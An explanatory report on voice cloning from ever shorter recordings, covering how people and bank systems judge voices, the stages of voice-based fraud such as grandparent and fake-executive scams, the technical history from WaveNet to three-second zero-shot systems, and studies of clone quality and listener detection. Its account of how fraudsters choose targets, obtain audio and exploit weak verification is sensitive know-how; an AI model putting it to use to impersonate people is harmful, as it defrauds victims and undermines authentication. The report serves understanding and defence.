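# Voice Cloning from Ever Shorter Recordings: Effects on Fraud and Authentication

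## Where a voice counts as proof of identity

Voice cloning software speaks new words in a particular person's voice. It works from a recording of that person, called reference audio. The amount of reference audio it needs has fallen from many hours of studio speech to a few seconds taken from a phone or a social media clip. Film dubbing, games and speech aids all use cloned voices. Fraudsters use them too, because a voice on the telephone still counts as proof of who is calling. Relatives, employees and bank computers all accept that proof, but each checks something different.

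A relative compares the caller's voice with remembered ones. *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices* (Lavan and McGettigan, 2023) describes how psychologists think this works. A listener remembers an average of all the voices they have heard, notices how a new voice differs from it, and compares those differences with stored patterns for the people they know. If the match is close enough, the listener recognises the person. People recognise a romantic partner's voice very accurately, even on hard tasks, but they do worse when the speaker shouts or disguises the voice.

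Strong emotion also makes it harder to tell voices apart. In the experiments in *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information*, listeners judged whether recordings came from the same person. Those who knew the voices mistook two different people for one about 10% of the time when the speech was calm, and about 26% of the time when it was highly expressive. On the expressive recordings, they were not significantly better at telling different people apart than listeners who had never heard the voices. A grandparent who hears a sobbing caller has to make this harder judgement. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, that people also lower their defences when the timbre of a voice resembles that of someone they know.

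Relatives and friends notice a person's way of speaking as well as the sound of their voice. Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, grew suspicious of a man posing as his friend the French defence minister because the impostor used the formal *vous* when the friend would have used *tu*, according to The Irish Times' *How fraudster who wore silicone mask of French minister stole millions*.

An employee usually has less to judge a voice by, since a clerk in accounts may have heard the chief executive at a few meetings, or never. The clerk can check whether the caller knows the right names and whether the request fits the business, but Luxembourg police's *Fake President scam* describes impostors who research a company beforehand so that they can answer such questions. FS-ISAC, a body through which financial firms share information about threats, adds in *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector* (2024)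 that attacks on junior staff exploit their trust in workplace instructions. For these employees the voice supports a claim to authority, so a rough likeness may be enough.

When a customer enrols, the bank's software turns some of their speech into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents how the person sounds, and the bank stores it as the customer's voiceprint. On a later call, the software computes a new embedding and accepts the caller if the two lists are close enough. Engineers call this speaker verification. It checks only the sound, so the caller's story has no effect on the score, though a bank may also ask for other proof. FS-ISAC accordingly lists fooling voice-recognition software and fooling a person as separate threats.

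Voice cloning software has used the same kind of measurement that banks use to verify a caller's voice. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) explains that researchers took embeddings trained for speaker verification and gave them to speech generators to describe the target voice. The generators could then copy a new voice from seconds of audio without further training. The embeddings captured rhythm, melody and emotion poorly, so an early clone of this kind could resemble its target in timbre but have the wrong delivery. A spouse might notice the wrong delivery, but software that scores only the embedding is much less likely to.

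### Typed speech and converted speech

A fraudster can use text-to-speech software to speak typed words in a target's voice, or voice conversion software to make their own speech sound like the target. Voice conversion can run live during a call if the software is fast enough, but delay is still a problem for models that need more computation.

Text-to-speech carries no trace of the fraudster's own accent, but typing every answer will leave odd pauses, so the method suits a short prepared plea better than an argument with a suspicious bookkeeper. Voice conversion lets the fraudster interrupt and improvise, but Sun and colleagues report that it typically transfers timbre and average intonation without reliably reproducing the target's accent.

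Definitions of voice cloning vary from paper to paper, according to the survey *Voice Cloning* (2025), which proposes a standard one based on text-to-speech and excludes voice conversion. Sun and colleagues also treat conversion as a separate technique. The difference matters little to the person who answers the phone, who hears new words in a copied voice either way. The distinction between fine-tuning and zero-shot cloning is more useful. Fine-tuning continues to train an existing model on recordings of one speaker, while zero-shot cloning copies a voice that was not in the model's training data, using only reference audio. Zero-shot cloning reduced the length of recording needed to seconds.

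### The steps of a voice fraud

Making the voice is one job among several. A fraud that uses a cloned voice normally runs in this order:

1. The fraudster chooses whom to imitate and whom to call. Social networks helped with this long before cloning. The FBI gave an example in a 2012 notice, which appears in East County Magazine's *The Grandparent Scam* (2012): a grandson mentions online that he is a photographer who often travels to Mexico, and the grandparents then hear from a "grandson" in Mexico who has lost his camera equipment and passport.
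2. The fraudster finds a recording. Executives appear in plenty of public audio and video. For junior staff, FS-ISAC points to phone calls and online meetings. For a family member, a short clip from something posted online will do, as the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, told the public in March 2023.
3. Software makes the clone.
4. The fraudster places the call, often behind a false number.
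5. The fraudster tells a story that makes the listener hurry and keep quiet. In a 2023 notice IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, described callers who invoke a judge's gag order and threaten the grandchild with jail if the grandparent breaks it.
6. The listener pays, by a route that is hard to reverse.
7. The fraudster moves the money out of reach. In boss fraud, where the caller poses as an executive, a business partner or their lawyer, the first transfer usually goes abroad.

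Cloning technology makes it easier to find a usable recording and to produce the voice. When a clone needed hours of clean speech, the only practical targets were people who recorded for a living or spoke in public a great deal. Almost anyone with a social media account becomes a practical target when a clone needs only seconds of speech.

Voice cloning does little for the rest of the scam. Placing calls was already nearly free. The Associated Press (2019) reported that many fraudsters could make thousands of untraceable calls for less than a penny each, and that some took personal data from the dark web. A better voice may make a weak story easier to believe, but someone still has to write a story that fits the listener's life and keep it going when the listener asks questions.

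Collecting the money is still laborious, and the methods have changed for reasons unrelated to speech software. In 2014 the FBI was warning mainly about wire transfers. By 2018, according to the FTC, one in four people aged 70 and over who reported a family or friend impostor scam said they had mailed cash, up from one in fourteen the year before. Later, scammers turned to couriers. IC3's *FBI Warns of a Grandparent Fraud Scheme Using Couriers* counted over 650 reports of possible grandparent scams between January 2020 and June 2021, and in more than 90 of them the victim said that someone, sometimes a ride-share driver, had collected the money from the house. Voice cloning does not remove the costs and risks of sending a driver to the door. According to CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026), the FTC's latest list of payment methods, from November 2026, includes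 cryptocurrency, payment apps and gift cards.

### The same scams without software

Criminals were committing boss fraud well before anyone could clone a voice from a phone clip. In 2005 a man telephoned Paris banks, posing as a secret agent fighting terrorist money-laundering, and persuaded one manager to leave him €358,000 in the lavatories of a bar. The security writer Bruce Schneier described the case in *$5M Bank Con* (2005) and concluded that security is "a people problem, not a technology problem".

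The con man was Gilbert Chikli. *Fake CEOs steal millions from global companies* (2016), an Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner, describes his later career. Israel extradited him to France in 2008 to stand trial for defrauding HSBC, Accenture and other companies of €6.1 million and for trying to extract over €70 million from at least 33 more. Others imitated him. In 2016 Israeli police arrested eight immigrants from Europe who, according to the police, had phoned large companies posing as senior executives. An investigator told the court that they had persuaded an employee of Kia Motors in France to transfer €462,000. DW reported that defendants in the affair had also tricked the German retailer Media Markt into sending nearly €1 million to an account it believed was Electrolux's.

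According to the Associated Press story, the Netanya callers had language skills and knew European business practice. The story doesn't mention any talent for mimicry, and the callers may not have needed it. It also cites an FBI estimate that such schemes had taken about $1.8 billion from companies worldwide in just over two years, although that figure does not separate phone calls from e-mail.

In Chikli's most elaborate scheme, an early target wanted better proof and insisted on seeing the French minister. The gang bought a silicone mask, and an impostor wore it on a blurry Skype call in front of a French flag. Most targets were not fooled, but DW reported that the Turkish businessman Inan Kirac wired $47 million, believing that he was paying a ransom for journalists held hostage in Syria.

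The family emergency scam, in which a supposed relative in trouble needs money at once, has an equally long record, and the FBI had been receiving reports of it since 2008. Its callers had a harder task than the Netanya group because they were impersonating someone whose voice the victim knew. They called late at night or early in the morning, and they blamed the unfamiliar voice on crying or a broken nose, two of the excuses listed in the City of Albuquerque's *Grandparent Scams*. The false grandchild could also say a few words and hand the phone to an accomplice whose voice the victim had never heard. IC3's *Telephone Scam Alleging a Relative Is in a Financial or Legal Crisis* (2014) describes accomplices posing as lawyers, police officers or embassy officials. According to AMBER Advocate, fake kidnappers sometimes played a generic recording of someone screaming instead of having anyone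 impersonate the victim.

Phone lines help impostors by making speakers harder to tell apart. A landline carries only part of the frequency range of speech. In *Talker identification under adverse auditory conditions*, Fan, Geng and colleagues (2026) played pairs of short sentences to 53 students, who judged whether one woman or two had spoken. The students were right 86% of the time when both recordings were clean, 75% when both came over a landline, and 61% when only one did. Guessing would have scored about 50%. The test was hard, since half the sentences were played backwards and the students did not know the speakers, so a mother would surely do better with her own daughter. But an employee who knows the chief executive from company videos and then takes a call is also comparing clean recordings with a phone voice, which is close to the 61% condition.

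The effect of easier cloning is hard to predict from the technology alone, because fraudsters had already found ways to earn millions without imitating a voice well. If the lack of a convincing voice was holding them back, cutting the recording needed from hours to seconds should bring more victims, and the people imitated should increasingly be private individuals with little public audio. If fraudsters are limited instead by getting paid and moving the money, the same change should affect how the calls sound much more than how much they earn. The bank's computer is a special case, because a matching voice can be enough to get into the account, and an excuse for sounding different, such as a broken nose, doesn't help the caller.

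## How the audio needed to clone a voice fell from hours to seconds

In 2016, a natural-sounding synthetic voice took about a day of studio recordings. Two years later, researchers at Google made rough copies of voices from clips of about five seconds, and since 2023 the usual claim has been three seconds. The requirement fell through four methods. With each one, the software learned more from other people's speech, so it needed less audio from the target.

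Commercial voice systems in 2016 mostly joined recordings together. Siri and Alexa assembled sentences from words and phrases that one person had recorded, and a new voice meant new recordings of every word the device might need, according to Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*. In November 2016 Adobe demonstrated a more sophisticated version on stage. Its VoCo software let an editor type a sentence and hear it in the voice of someone who had supplied 20 minutes of speech. VoCo cut the 20 minutes into tiny pieces, looked for pieces that matched the wanted sounds, and favoured long unbroken stretches with smooth joins. Its developer, the Princeton doctoral student Zeyu Jin, explained this in fxguide's *What sorcery is this?* after many viewers had assumed that it used a neural network. Princeton University's *Technology edits voices like text* describes a more modest system,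 with the researchers still working towards longer phrases and whole sentences, so the stage demonstration may have shown the method at its best.

Software of this kind can't do much with a very short recording. If the target never made a certain sound with roughly the right neighboring sounds, the software has nothing suitable to paste in.

### One model for one speaker

A digital recording of speech contains at least 16,000 numbers per second. In *WaveNet*, van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network at Google DeepMind to generate the sound wave directly, predicting each number from the ones before it. To make the network speak a chosen sentence, they also gave it the order and length of the sounds in that sentence and how the pitch should move.

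The network started with no knowledge of speech, so it had to learn from one speaker's recordings how vowels and consonants sound, how each runs into the next, and what that particular speaker sounds like. The English voice took 24.6 hours of recordings from a professional speaker, and the Mandarin voice took 34.8 hours from another.

Preparing the description of the text took specialist work. In *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017) replaced that work with a second neural network. Their system, Tacotron 2, reads plain letters and predicts a mel spectrogram, which records how much energy the speech has in each of 80 frequency bands, 80 times a second. A modified WaveNet turns the spectrogram into sound. The team again used 24.6 hours of speech from one professional speaker. Listeners rated the result 4.53 out of 5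 for naturalness, against 4.58 for the real recordings.

Neither team tried to find the minimum amount of speech needed. The WaveNet team used the databases behind Google's existing voices, so 24.6 hours was simply the amount Google had. In *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (2018), Arık, Chen and colleagues at Baidu wrote that a single-speaker model needed about 20 hours.

The WaveNet team also trained one network on 109 speakers at once, with a label identifying the speaker. The recordings totaled 44 hours, or about 24 minutes per speaker. The network predicted unheard speech better after training on all the speakers than on just one, which van den Oord and colleagues took as a sign that it was applying what it learned from one voice to the others. Pooling speakers cut the audio recorded from each person from a day to less than half an hour. But the network could only speak in voices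 from its training data, so a new person's recordings had to be included from the start.

### Fine-tuning a model of many speakers

The next step was to add a new voice to a system already trained on others. Lyrebird, a start-up in Montreal, announced in 2017 that it could copy a voice from a one-minute sample. "Different voices share a lot of information," its co-founder Alexandre de Brébisson told Scientific American, and once a system had learned several voices, it could learn another much faster.

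In a detailed version of this idea, Arık and colleagues first trained a model on 820 hours of audiobook recordings from 2,484 people. The model had a separate speaker embedding for each person and used the same remaining parameters for everyone. To add a new voice, they fine-tuned the model on a few transcribed clips of that voice.

The researchers adapted the model to a new speaker in two ways. The first adjusted only the speaker's embedding, a list of 128 numbers, and took about eight hours for each voice. The second adjusted the whole model, about 25 million numbers, and took between half a minute and five minutes. Adjusting the whole model gave the better copy once there were more than five clips. With fewer, the model was likely to memorise the clips instead of learning the voice, so the researchers had to stop the training early. They tested up to 100 clips. The median clip in the collection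 they were cloning from lasts 3.3 seconds, so ten clips come to about half a minute.

In *YourTTS*, Casanova, Weber and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a later model on 20 to 61 seconds of speech from each of four people. They mixed the new clips with the original training data so that the model kept its other abilities while learning the new voice. Even 20 seconds gave a close likeness, but the speech sounded less natural, and they advised using more than 45 seconds.

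Fine-tuning produces an altered model, or at least a new embedding, for each cloned voice. Each one takes computing time and usually requires a transcript.

### A separate speaker encoder

A speaker encoder is a network that computes the embedding directly from a clip, without fine-tuning. Arık and colleagues also built one. When they trained it together with the speech generator, it tended to produce an average voice, so they had to train the two parts separately. The encoder could then process a new voice in a few seconds.

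In *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018), Jia, Zhang and colleagues trained their encoder for speaker verification, so it learned only to tell people apart. They trained it on 1.6-second snippets to produce similar embeddings for snippets from the same person and dissimilar ones for snippets from different people. This training needs no transcripts and tolerates background noise, so Google could use 36 million clips from 18,000 people who had spoken to its voice search.

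To clone a voice, the encoder splits the reference audio into overlapping windows of 0.8 seconds, computes an embedding for each and averages them into one list of 256 numbers. A generator based on Tacotron 2 produces a spectrogram from the text and that list, and a WaveNet turns the spectrogram into sound. The generator was trained on 436 hours of transcribed audiobooks read by about 1,200 people. The tests used reference clips of about five seconds.

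An embedding this small holds limited information about a person. Jia and colleagues found that longer clips soon stopped helping and concluded that benefiting from more audio would require going back to fine-tuning.

### Continuing a recording

Chatbots are built on language models, which predict the next fragment of text, or token, from the tokens before it, and so can continue a passage in a similar style. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) applied the same method to sound. Its system, VALL-E, treats a three-second recording of the target as the opening of a passage and continues it with new words in a similar voice.

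VALL-E first converts sound into tokens using EnCodec, an existing neural network for compressing audio. EnCodec cuts speech into 75 frames a second and describes each frame with eight tokens, called codes, each chosen from a list of 1,024 patterns. The first code identifies the pattern closest to the frame, and each later code describes the error that remains after the codes before it. The early codes carry broad properties, including who is speaking, and the later ones add fine detail. A three-second recording becomes 225 frames, or 1,800 codes.

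Suppose that the new sentence takes five seconds to say. VALL-E produces it as follows:

1. Software converts the words of the three-second recording, and then the new sentence, into one string of phonemes, the basic speech sounds of a language.
2. EnCodec turns the recording into codes.
3. A first language model takes the phonemes, followed by the first-level codes of the recording. It predicts the next first-level code, adds it to the sequence and predicts again, until it predicts an end marker. Five seconds takes about 375 predictions.
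4. A second model fills in the other seven levels. It handles one level at a time but all the frames together, so seven passes produce the remaining 2,625 codes. It uses the phonemes, all eight levels of the recording, and the levels that are already complete.
5. EnCodec's decoder turns the finished codes into sound.

If x stands for the phonemes, a for the codes of the recording and c₁, c₂, … for the new first-level codes, the first model computes

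p(c₁, c₂, …, c_T | x, a) = ∏ₜ p(cₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁, a, x)

This is the formula for an ordinary language model with a prompt. The first model predicts one code at a time, so the length of the spoken sentence can vary with the speaker's pace. The second model doesn't need to do this because the length is already set, so it can work much faster. The first model also picks each code partly at random, so the same text and clip produce slightly different speech each time.

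Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on about 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by some 7,000 people. The recordings had no transcripts, so the team generated them with speech recognition software. They trained the first model to predict each code in a 10-to-20-second stretch of audio from the codes before it. Because one person reads the whole stretch, the model can predict well only if it continues in the same voice, so it learns to copy voices without being explicitly trained to do so. Zero-shot cloning applies this ability to a recording of someone who was not in the training data.

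The team withheld the recording's codes from the first model to test where the voice comes from. Speaker similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1, dropped from 0.585 to 0.236, while the share of wrong words stayed at 5.9%. So the phonemes determine the words, and the recording supplies most of the voice. A clip from an echoing room also produced echoing speech, and an angry clip produced angry speech. VALL-E sometimes dropped, blurred or repeated words. It did worse on a test set with many accents, which the team attributed to training on audiobooks that did not cover those accents.

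Later systems have mostly kept the design. *VALL-E 2* (2024) uses the same kind of prompt but predicts several frames per step, and *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025) describes tokenising, predicting and decoding as the typical arrangement. Qwen3-TTS, which the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen team released in January 2026, also follows this design. According to the team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), it was trained on over 5 million hours of speech in ten languages and clones a voice from three seconds of audio. Its tokeniser turns those three seconds into about 600 codes, a third as many as VALL-E used.

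Qwen3-TTS still offers the older method, which computes a speaker embedding from a clip. It can also take a clip with its transcript and continue the speech, which keeps more of the person's rhythm and melody. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with three rival systems and found that the kind of speech (read aloud, emotional, from meetings or from air-traffic control) explained four times more of the variation in the results than the choice of system did.

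### The claims by date

In March 2024, OpenAI disclosed Voice Engine, which copied a voice from a single 15-second sample. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) dates the system's development to late 2022, shortly before Microsoft published VALL-E. The table compares Voice Engine with the other systems, and its fourth column gives the speech that developers used to build each one before they had any recording of the target.

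| Date | System | Audio from the target | Speech from other people | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | WaveNet (van den Oord and colleagues) | 24.6 hours (English), 34.8 hours (Mandarin) | None | Research paper |
| November 2016 | Adobe VoCo (fxguide) | 20 minutes | Not stated | Demonstration |
| 2017 | Lyrebird (Scientific American) | 1 minute | Not stated | Demonstration of a planned product |
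| December 2017 | Tacotron 2 (Shen and colleagues) | 24.6 hours | None | Research paper |
| February 2018 | Baidu's fine-tuning (Arık and colleagues) | 1 to 100 clips of a few seconds | 820 hours, 2,484 speakers | Research paper |
| June 2018 | Google's speaker encoder (Jia and colleagues) | About 5 seconds | 36 million clips from 18,000 speakers, plus 436 transcribed hours | Research paper |
| December 2021 | YourTTS, fine-tuned (Casanova and colleagues) | 20 to 61 seconds | About 1,200 speakers | Research paper, with the model released |
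| January 2023 | VALL-E (Wang and colleagues) | 3 seconds | About 60,000 hours, some 7,000 speakers | Research paper |
| March 2024 | Voice Engine (OpenAI) | 15 seconds | Not stated | Demonstration, in a preview for selected partners |
| January 2026 | Qwen3-TTS (*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*) | 3 seconds | Over 5 million hours | Research paper, with the models released |

Some of these numbers are the lengths of audio that teams happened to use in their tests, and others are companies' descriptions of what their systems need. None is a threshold below which cloning fails. The numbers also don't measure how good the cloned voice sounds. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, heard a buzz and a faint robotic quality in voices that Lyrebird cloned from one minute of audio. Tacotron 2 was trained on a day of studio speech, and listeners rated its voice almost as highly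 as a real one.

The amount of audio needed did not fall steadily from year to year. Fine-tuning in 2021 used more audio than the speaker encoder of 2018 because Casanova and colleagues wanted to improve results for voices that their encoder handled badly. Researchers had also reported cloning voices from a few seconds of audio five years before VALL-E. The improvement in 2023 was mostly in how closely the cloned voice matched the speaker. Given the same three-second clips of people absent from its training data, VALL-E scored 0.580 for speaker similarity and YourTTS, without fine-tuning, scored 0.337. Two real recordings of the same person scored 0.754.

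### Why the target now supplies so little

To speak in someone's voice, a model has to learn how the language sounds in general, how voices differ, and what is particular to that person's voice. Single-speaker models had to learn all of this from one person's recordings. Later methods first train on recordings of thousands of other people, a stage called pretraining, to learn how the language sounds and how voices differ. The target's clip then only has to supply what is particular to the target's voice.

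Jia and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They kept the generator's training data the same and trained the speaker encoder on different numbers of people. Listeners rated the clones' similarity to the target at 2.23 out of 5 when the encoder was trained on 1,200 people, 2.43 with 2,400, 2.54 with 8,400 and 3.03 with 18,000. The clips from the targets stayed the same length, so the improvement came from the additional speakers in the encoder's training data. The comparison is imperfect because the largest set came from voice search and the others from audiobooks and celebrity interviews, and the smallest encoder also had a smaller network. Baidu similarly found that an encoder trained on only 84 people handled new voices poorly.

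The YourTTS fine-tuning test shows how limited pretraining affects voice cloning. The model had learned from over a thousand English speakers but only one Portuguese speaker, a man. Without fine-tuning, its copies of two English speakers scored above 4 out of 5 for similarity, and fine-tuning hardly changed that. Its copy of a Portuguese woman scored 2.77, which rose to 4.43 after fine-tuning on 20 seconds of her speech. The test covered only four people, but the results fit the explanation that a model needs more of the target's speech when it has learned less about similar voices.

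VALL-E's lead over YourTTS is weaker evidence, because the two systems differ in design as well as in data. The growth in data between 2018 and 2023 is also easy to overstate. If the median clip in Google's voice search collection, 3.9 seconds, is typical, its 36 million clips come to roughly 39,000 hours, about two-thirds of VALL-E's 60,000. But Google used those clips only to train a component that tells voices apart, and trained its speech generator on 436 hours of other recordings. Automatic transcripts let Microsoft use all 60,000 hours to teach one system both how people sound and how to speak like them.

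Qwen3-TTS learned from the equivalent of 570 years of continuous talking, about 200,000 times as much speech as Tacotron 2. Meanwhile, the speech needed from the target speaker fell from 24.6 hours to three seconds, a factor of about 30,000. The developer does the pretraining only once, and adding another voice afterward takes little computing. For example, the encoder that Arık and colleagues built added a person in 1.5 to 3.5 seconds of computing.

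The claimed minimum has stayed at three seconds since 2023, even though Qwen3-TTS was trained on more than 80 times as much speech as VALL-E. The figure is partly a convention that lets researchers compare their systems with earlier ones, but there is probably also a real limit close to it. A clip of a second or two contains few of a person's speech sounds and almost nothing of how they pause, hurry or stress a word, so the model has to fill the gaps with patterns it learned from other people's speech.

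Developers have also relaxed the demands on recording quality. Wang and colleagues noted that earlier systems needed clean studio speech and got worse when trained on audio collected from the internet. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), which describes another system from July 2026, reports tests on reference clips that were originally noisy, echoing or unclear, rather than clean recordings with noise added afterwards. The system has no separate cleaning mode for such clips. On the noisy and echoing ones, it got at most about 1.2% of words wrong, and its speaker similarity stayed above 0.74.

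## How good a clone made from a few seconds is

Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, describe a commercial Turkish voice-cloning system that accepts clips as short as three seconds, though they advise customers to supply 20 to 30 seconds. A longer clip usually gives a closer copy, but how much closer depends on the system, the clip and how researchers score the result.

### How researchers score a clone

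The most common score is speaker similarity. Software computes a speaker embedding from the clone and another from a real recording of the target, then takes the cosine of the angle between them, so identical embeddings score 1. Word error rate measures intelligibility as the share of words that speech recognition software gets wrong when it transcribes the clone. Listeners also rate clips from 1 to 5 for naturalness or for likeness to a real recording.

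Similarity scores from different speaker verification networks are not on a common scale. Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), who added voice cloning to software that generates video with sound, scored one set of clones with three such networks and got averages of 0.77, 0.94 and 0.87. The choice of network also changed the ranking of systems. IndexTTS2 scored higher than the smaller Qwen3-TTS model on one network (0.695 to 0.678) and lower on another (0.885 to 0.936).

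A clone's score also depends on which real recording researchers compare it with. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, tested 16 set-ups on clean recordings in 35 languages. In 14 of the set-ups, the clones scored higher than a second clip of the real speaker. People sound a little different each time they record, while a clone tends to copy the delivery and room sound of one clip. A high score can therefore reflect a match to the clip more than to the person. An early version of Clark and colleagues' model scored about 58 out of 100 against the clip it had copied, and 52 against another recording of the same speaker.

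Word error rate can be similarly misleading. In the same tests, the recognition software got 9.7% of the words wrong in the real clean recordings, but only 5.6% in clones from Fish Audio Drama 3, an open model. Clear diction lowers the error rate whether or not the voice sounds like the target.

Similarity scores of 0.56 in one paper and 0.77 in another don't show which clone is better. To measure how much a longer recording improves a clone, researchers have to vary the recording's length and keep everything else the same.

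### What extra seconds are worth

Several groups tested clones made from recordings of different lengths in 2026. Mikheev and colleagues made 82 test runs with English speakers. In *MambaVoiceCloning*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid crowd workers to rate clones made from two to eight seconds of speech. *RSE-TTS* (2026) used excerpts of increasing length from recordings of 30 people. Saygili and colleagues tested only four speakers but used recordings of up to two minutes, and *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* (2026) used recordings of up to half an hour.

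| Study | Recording lengths | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikheev and colleagues | About 1 second upward | Speaker similarity | Rises to a plateau at 4 seconds; drops sharply below 2 on one network |
| Kumar and colleagues | 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds | Listener ratings of likeness, out of 5 | 3.87, 3.94, 4.02 and 4.03 |
| *RSE-TTS* | 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds | Speaker similarity | 0.378, 0.448, 0.518 and 0.569 |
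| Saygili and colleagues | 5 to 120 seconds | Speaker similarity | 0.56 at 5 seconds, 0.64 to 0.67 at 20 to 30; speech breaks down at longer lengths |
| *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* | 30 seconds to 30 minutes | Speaker similarity, plus measures of rhythm and intonation | Similarity about flat; rhythm and intonation improve up to about 10 minutes |

The curves level off at different points partly because the systems use the recording differently. Mikheev and colleagues trained their model on reference clips of at most four seconds, so it had little chance to learn to use longer ones. They suspect that the sharp drop below two seconds comes from the speaker encoder rather than from the part that generates speech. Kumar and colleagues' system averages the whole clip into one list of numbers, and after six seconds a little more speech hardly changes the average.

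In *RSE-TTS*, the software condenses the clip and its transcript into eight such lists, and similarity was still rising at 24 seconds. The test probably understates the value of a longer recording, because even the three-second clones used a separate speaker embedding taken from the full 24-second clip.

The breakdown in Saygili and colleagues' test is a fault of one model. When that model worked from a 60-second recording, recognition software got 47% of the characters in its speech wrong, and the error rate rose to 90% with a 120-second recording. The model in *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* kept working with recordings many times longer.

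In that study, more speech taught the system how a person paces a sentence and which words they stress, but the similarity score barely changed because it mostly reflects timbre.

The length of a clip is also a poor guide to how good its clone will be. Turetzky and Adi (2026), in *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?*, cut many candidate clips from YouTube recordings and ran them through four systems. The choice of clip substantially changed how intelligible, natural and lifelike the clones were. The systems mostly agreed on which clip gave the closest likeness, but much less on which gave clear speech. *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) found no consistent effect of length, and some speakers' clones got worse with longer recordings. The researchers had made some of the long recordings by joining short ones, and the unnatural joins may have hidden any benefit.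 They concluded that clean, continuous speech matters more than duration.

Fine-tuning still gives a closer copy when minutes of speech are available. Saygili and colleagues fine-tuned their model on one to five minutes of speech from each speaker, and average similarity for four people rose from 0.65 to 0.77. They caution against reading much into differences below about 0.05, but this gain was 0.12.

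Clones made from very short clips may fool people almost as well as clones made from longer ones. Kumar and colleagues' raters scored clones made from two seconds of speech only 0.16 points lower for likeness than clones made from eight seconds, and the margins of error overlap. However, the clips were recordings of people reading sentences, and a fraudster working from a phone video would have other problems besides length.

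### What a longer recording does not fix

Background noise in a reference clip can make a model skip words as well as degrade the cloned voice. When the noise was only 12 decibels quieter than the speech, Saygili and colleagues' model skipped 29% to 49% of the words. In *Zero-Shot TTS With Enhanced Audio Prompts* (2026), cleaning the clips first made both models tested sound better but less like the original speaker, perhaps because the cleaning removed some of the voice along with the noise.

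Some designs tolerate poor recordings much better than others. Clark and colleagues' system can work directly from a clip's sound or from an embedding of it. The direct method scored 58 for similarity on recordings from everyday settings and 77 on clean ones, while the embedding method scored 77 and 83. Noise seems to be becoming less of an obstacle, since Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, the July 2026 system, got almost every word right from noisy clips.

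Accent is another source of error. Saygili and colleagues' model, trained only on Turkish speech, scored 0.41 for similarity when producing Turkish from an English recording. A model more than four times its size, initially trained on 30 languages, scored 0.64. In Mikheev and colleagues' tests, similarity fell by only about 0.05 when the clip and text were in different languages. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review, reports that in experiments with cloned voices, differences in accent biased people's judgements of whether two recordings came from the same person. A clone with the right timbre but a slightly wrong accent may therefore fail to convince someone who knows the target.

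A calm clip contains no example of the target crying, so the software has to base the crying on how other people cry. Similarity scores are a poor check on the result. *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026) compared real recordings of four speakers reading the same sentences in different styles. Similarity to a recording of the same person's ordinary voice was 0.31 lower for whispering, 0.19 lower for laughing and 0.18 lower for a sad reading. Even a perfect clone of a sobbing person would thus score badly against a calm recording. This gap may not hinder a fraudster much, since people who know a voice also struggle to identify it when the speech is highly expressive.

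A phone line's narrow frequency range hides some of a clone's faults from the listener. It also limits a fraudster who records the target over the phone, because the cloning software then has to estimate the missing frequencies.

Delay is no longer much of an obstacle for speech generated from typed text. Clark and colleagues' system starts speaking 85 milliseconds after a request on a data-centre chip, within 450 milliseconds on a laptop and within 800 on a phone. Saygili and colleagues measured 109 milliseconds for a cloned voice on their server. These times don't include composing the reply, which a person or software can do. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) mentions Daisy, an AI agent that the phone company O2 released to waste scammers' time in conversation. Daisy plays an invented character, but a program posing as someone's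 daughter would need information that the daughter has.

### Whether listeners notice

Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, tested 529 people in English and Mandarin. Those who judged one clip at a time caught 73% of the fakes but also called about a third of the real clips fake. Others heard a real and a fake version of the same sentence and picked out the fake 86% of the time, but someone answering a phone doesn't have the real version to compare. Hearing five examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly.

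That study provides little evidence about short recordings. For each language, it used a separate model trained on one woman's speech, and the English recordings total about 24 hours. Its speech software was also of an older generation than today's zero-shot systems.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, came closer to what a fraudster could do. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with the instant cloning service of ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices, using two recordings of each person. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard two clips of different sentences and judged whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some voices were artificial. The table gives the median listener's answers.

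| Pair of clips | How often the median listener answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and that person's clone | 83% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

The last row rules out the possibility that listeners simply said "same" to everything. The clones were still imperfect, as 27% of listeners accepted every clone they heard, compared with 59% who accepted every pair of real clips.

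In the other experiment, 300 listeners judged single clips as real or AI-generated. They were right about 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. Longer clips were easier to judge, and spontaneous answers were easier than sentences read aloud. In a follow-up with 30 people, the median accuracy was 57% for read speech and 77% for spontaneous speech. It used only 25 clips and could not separate the effect of spontaneity from that of length.

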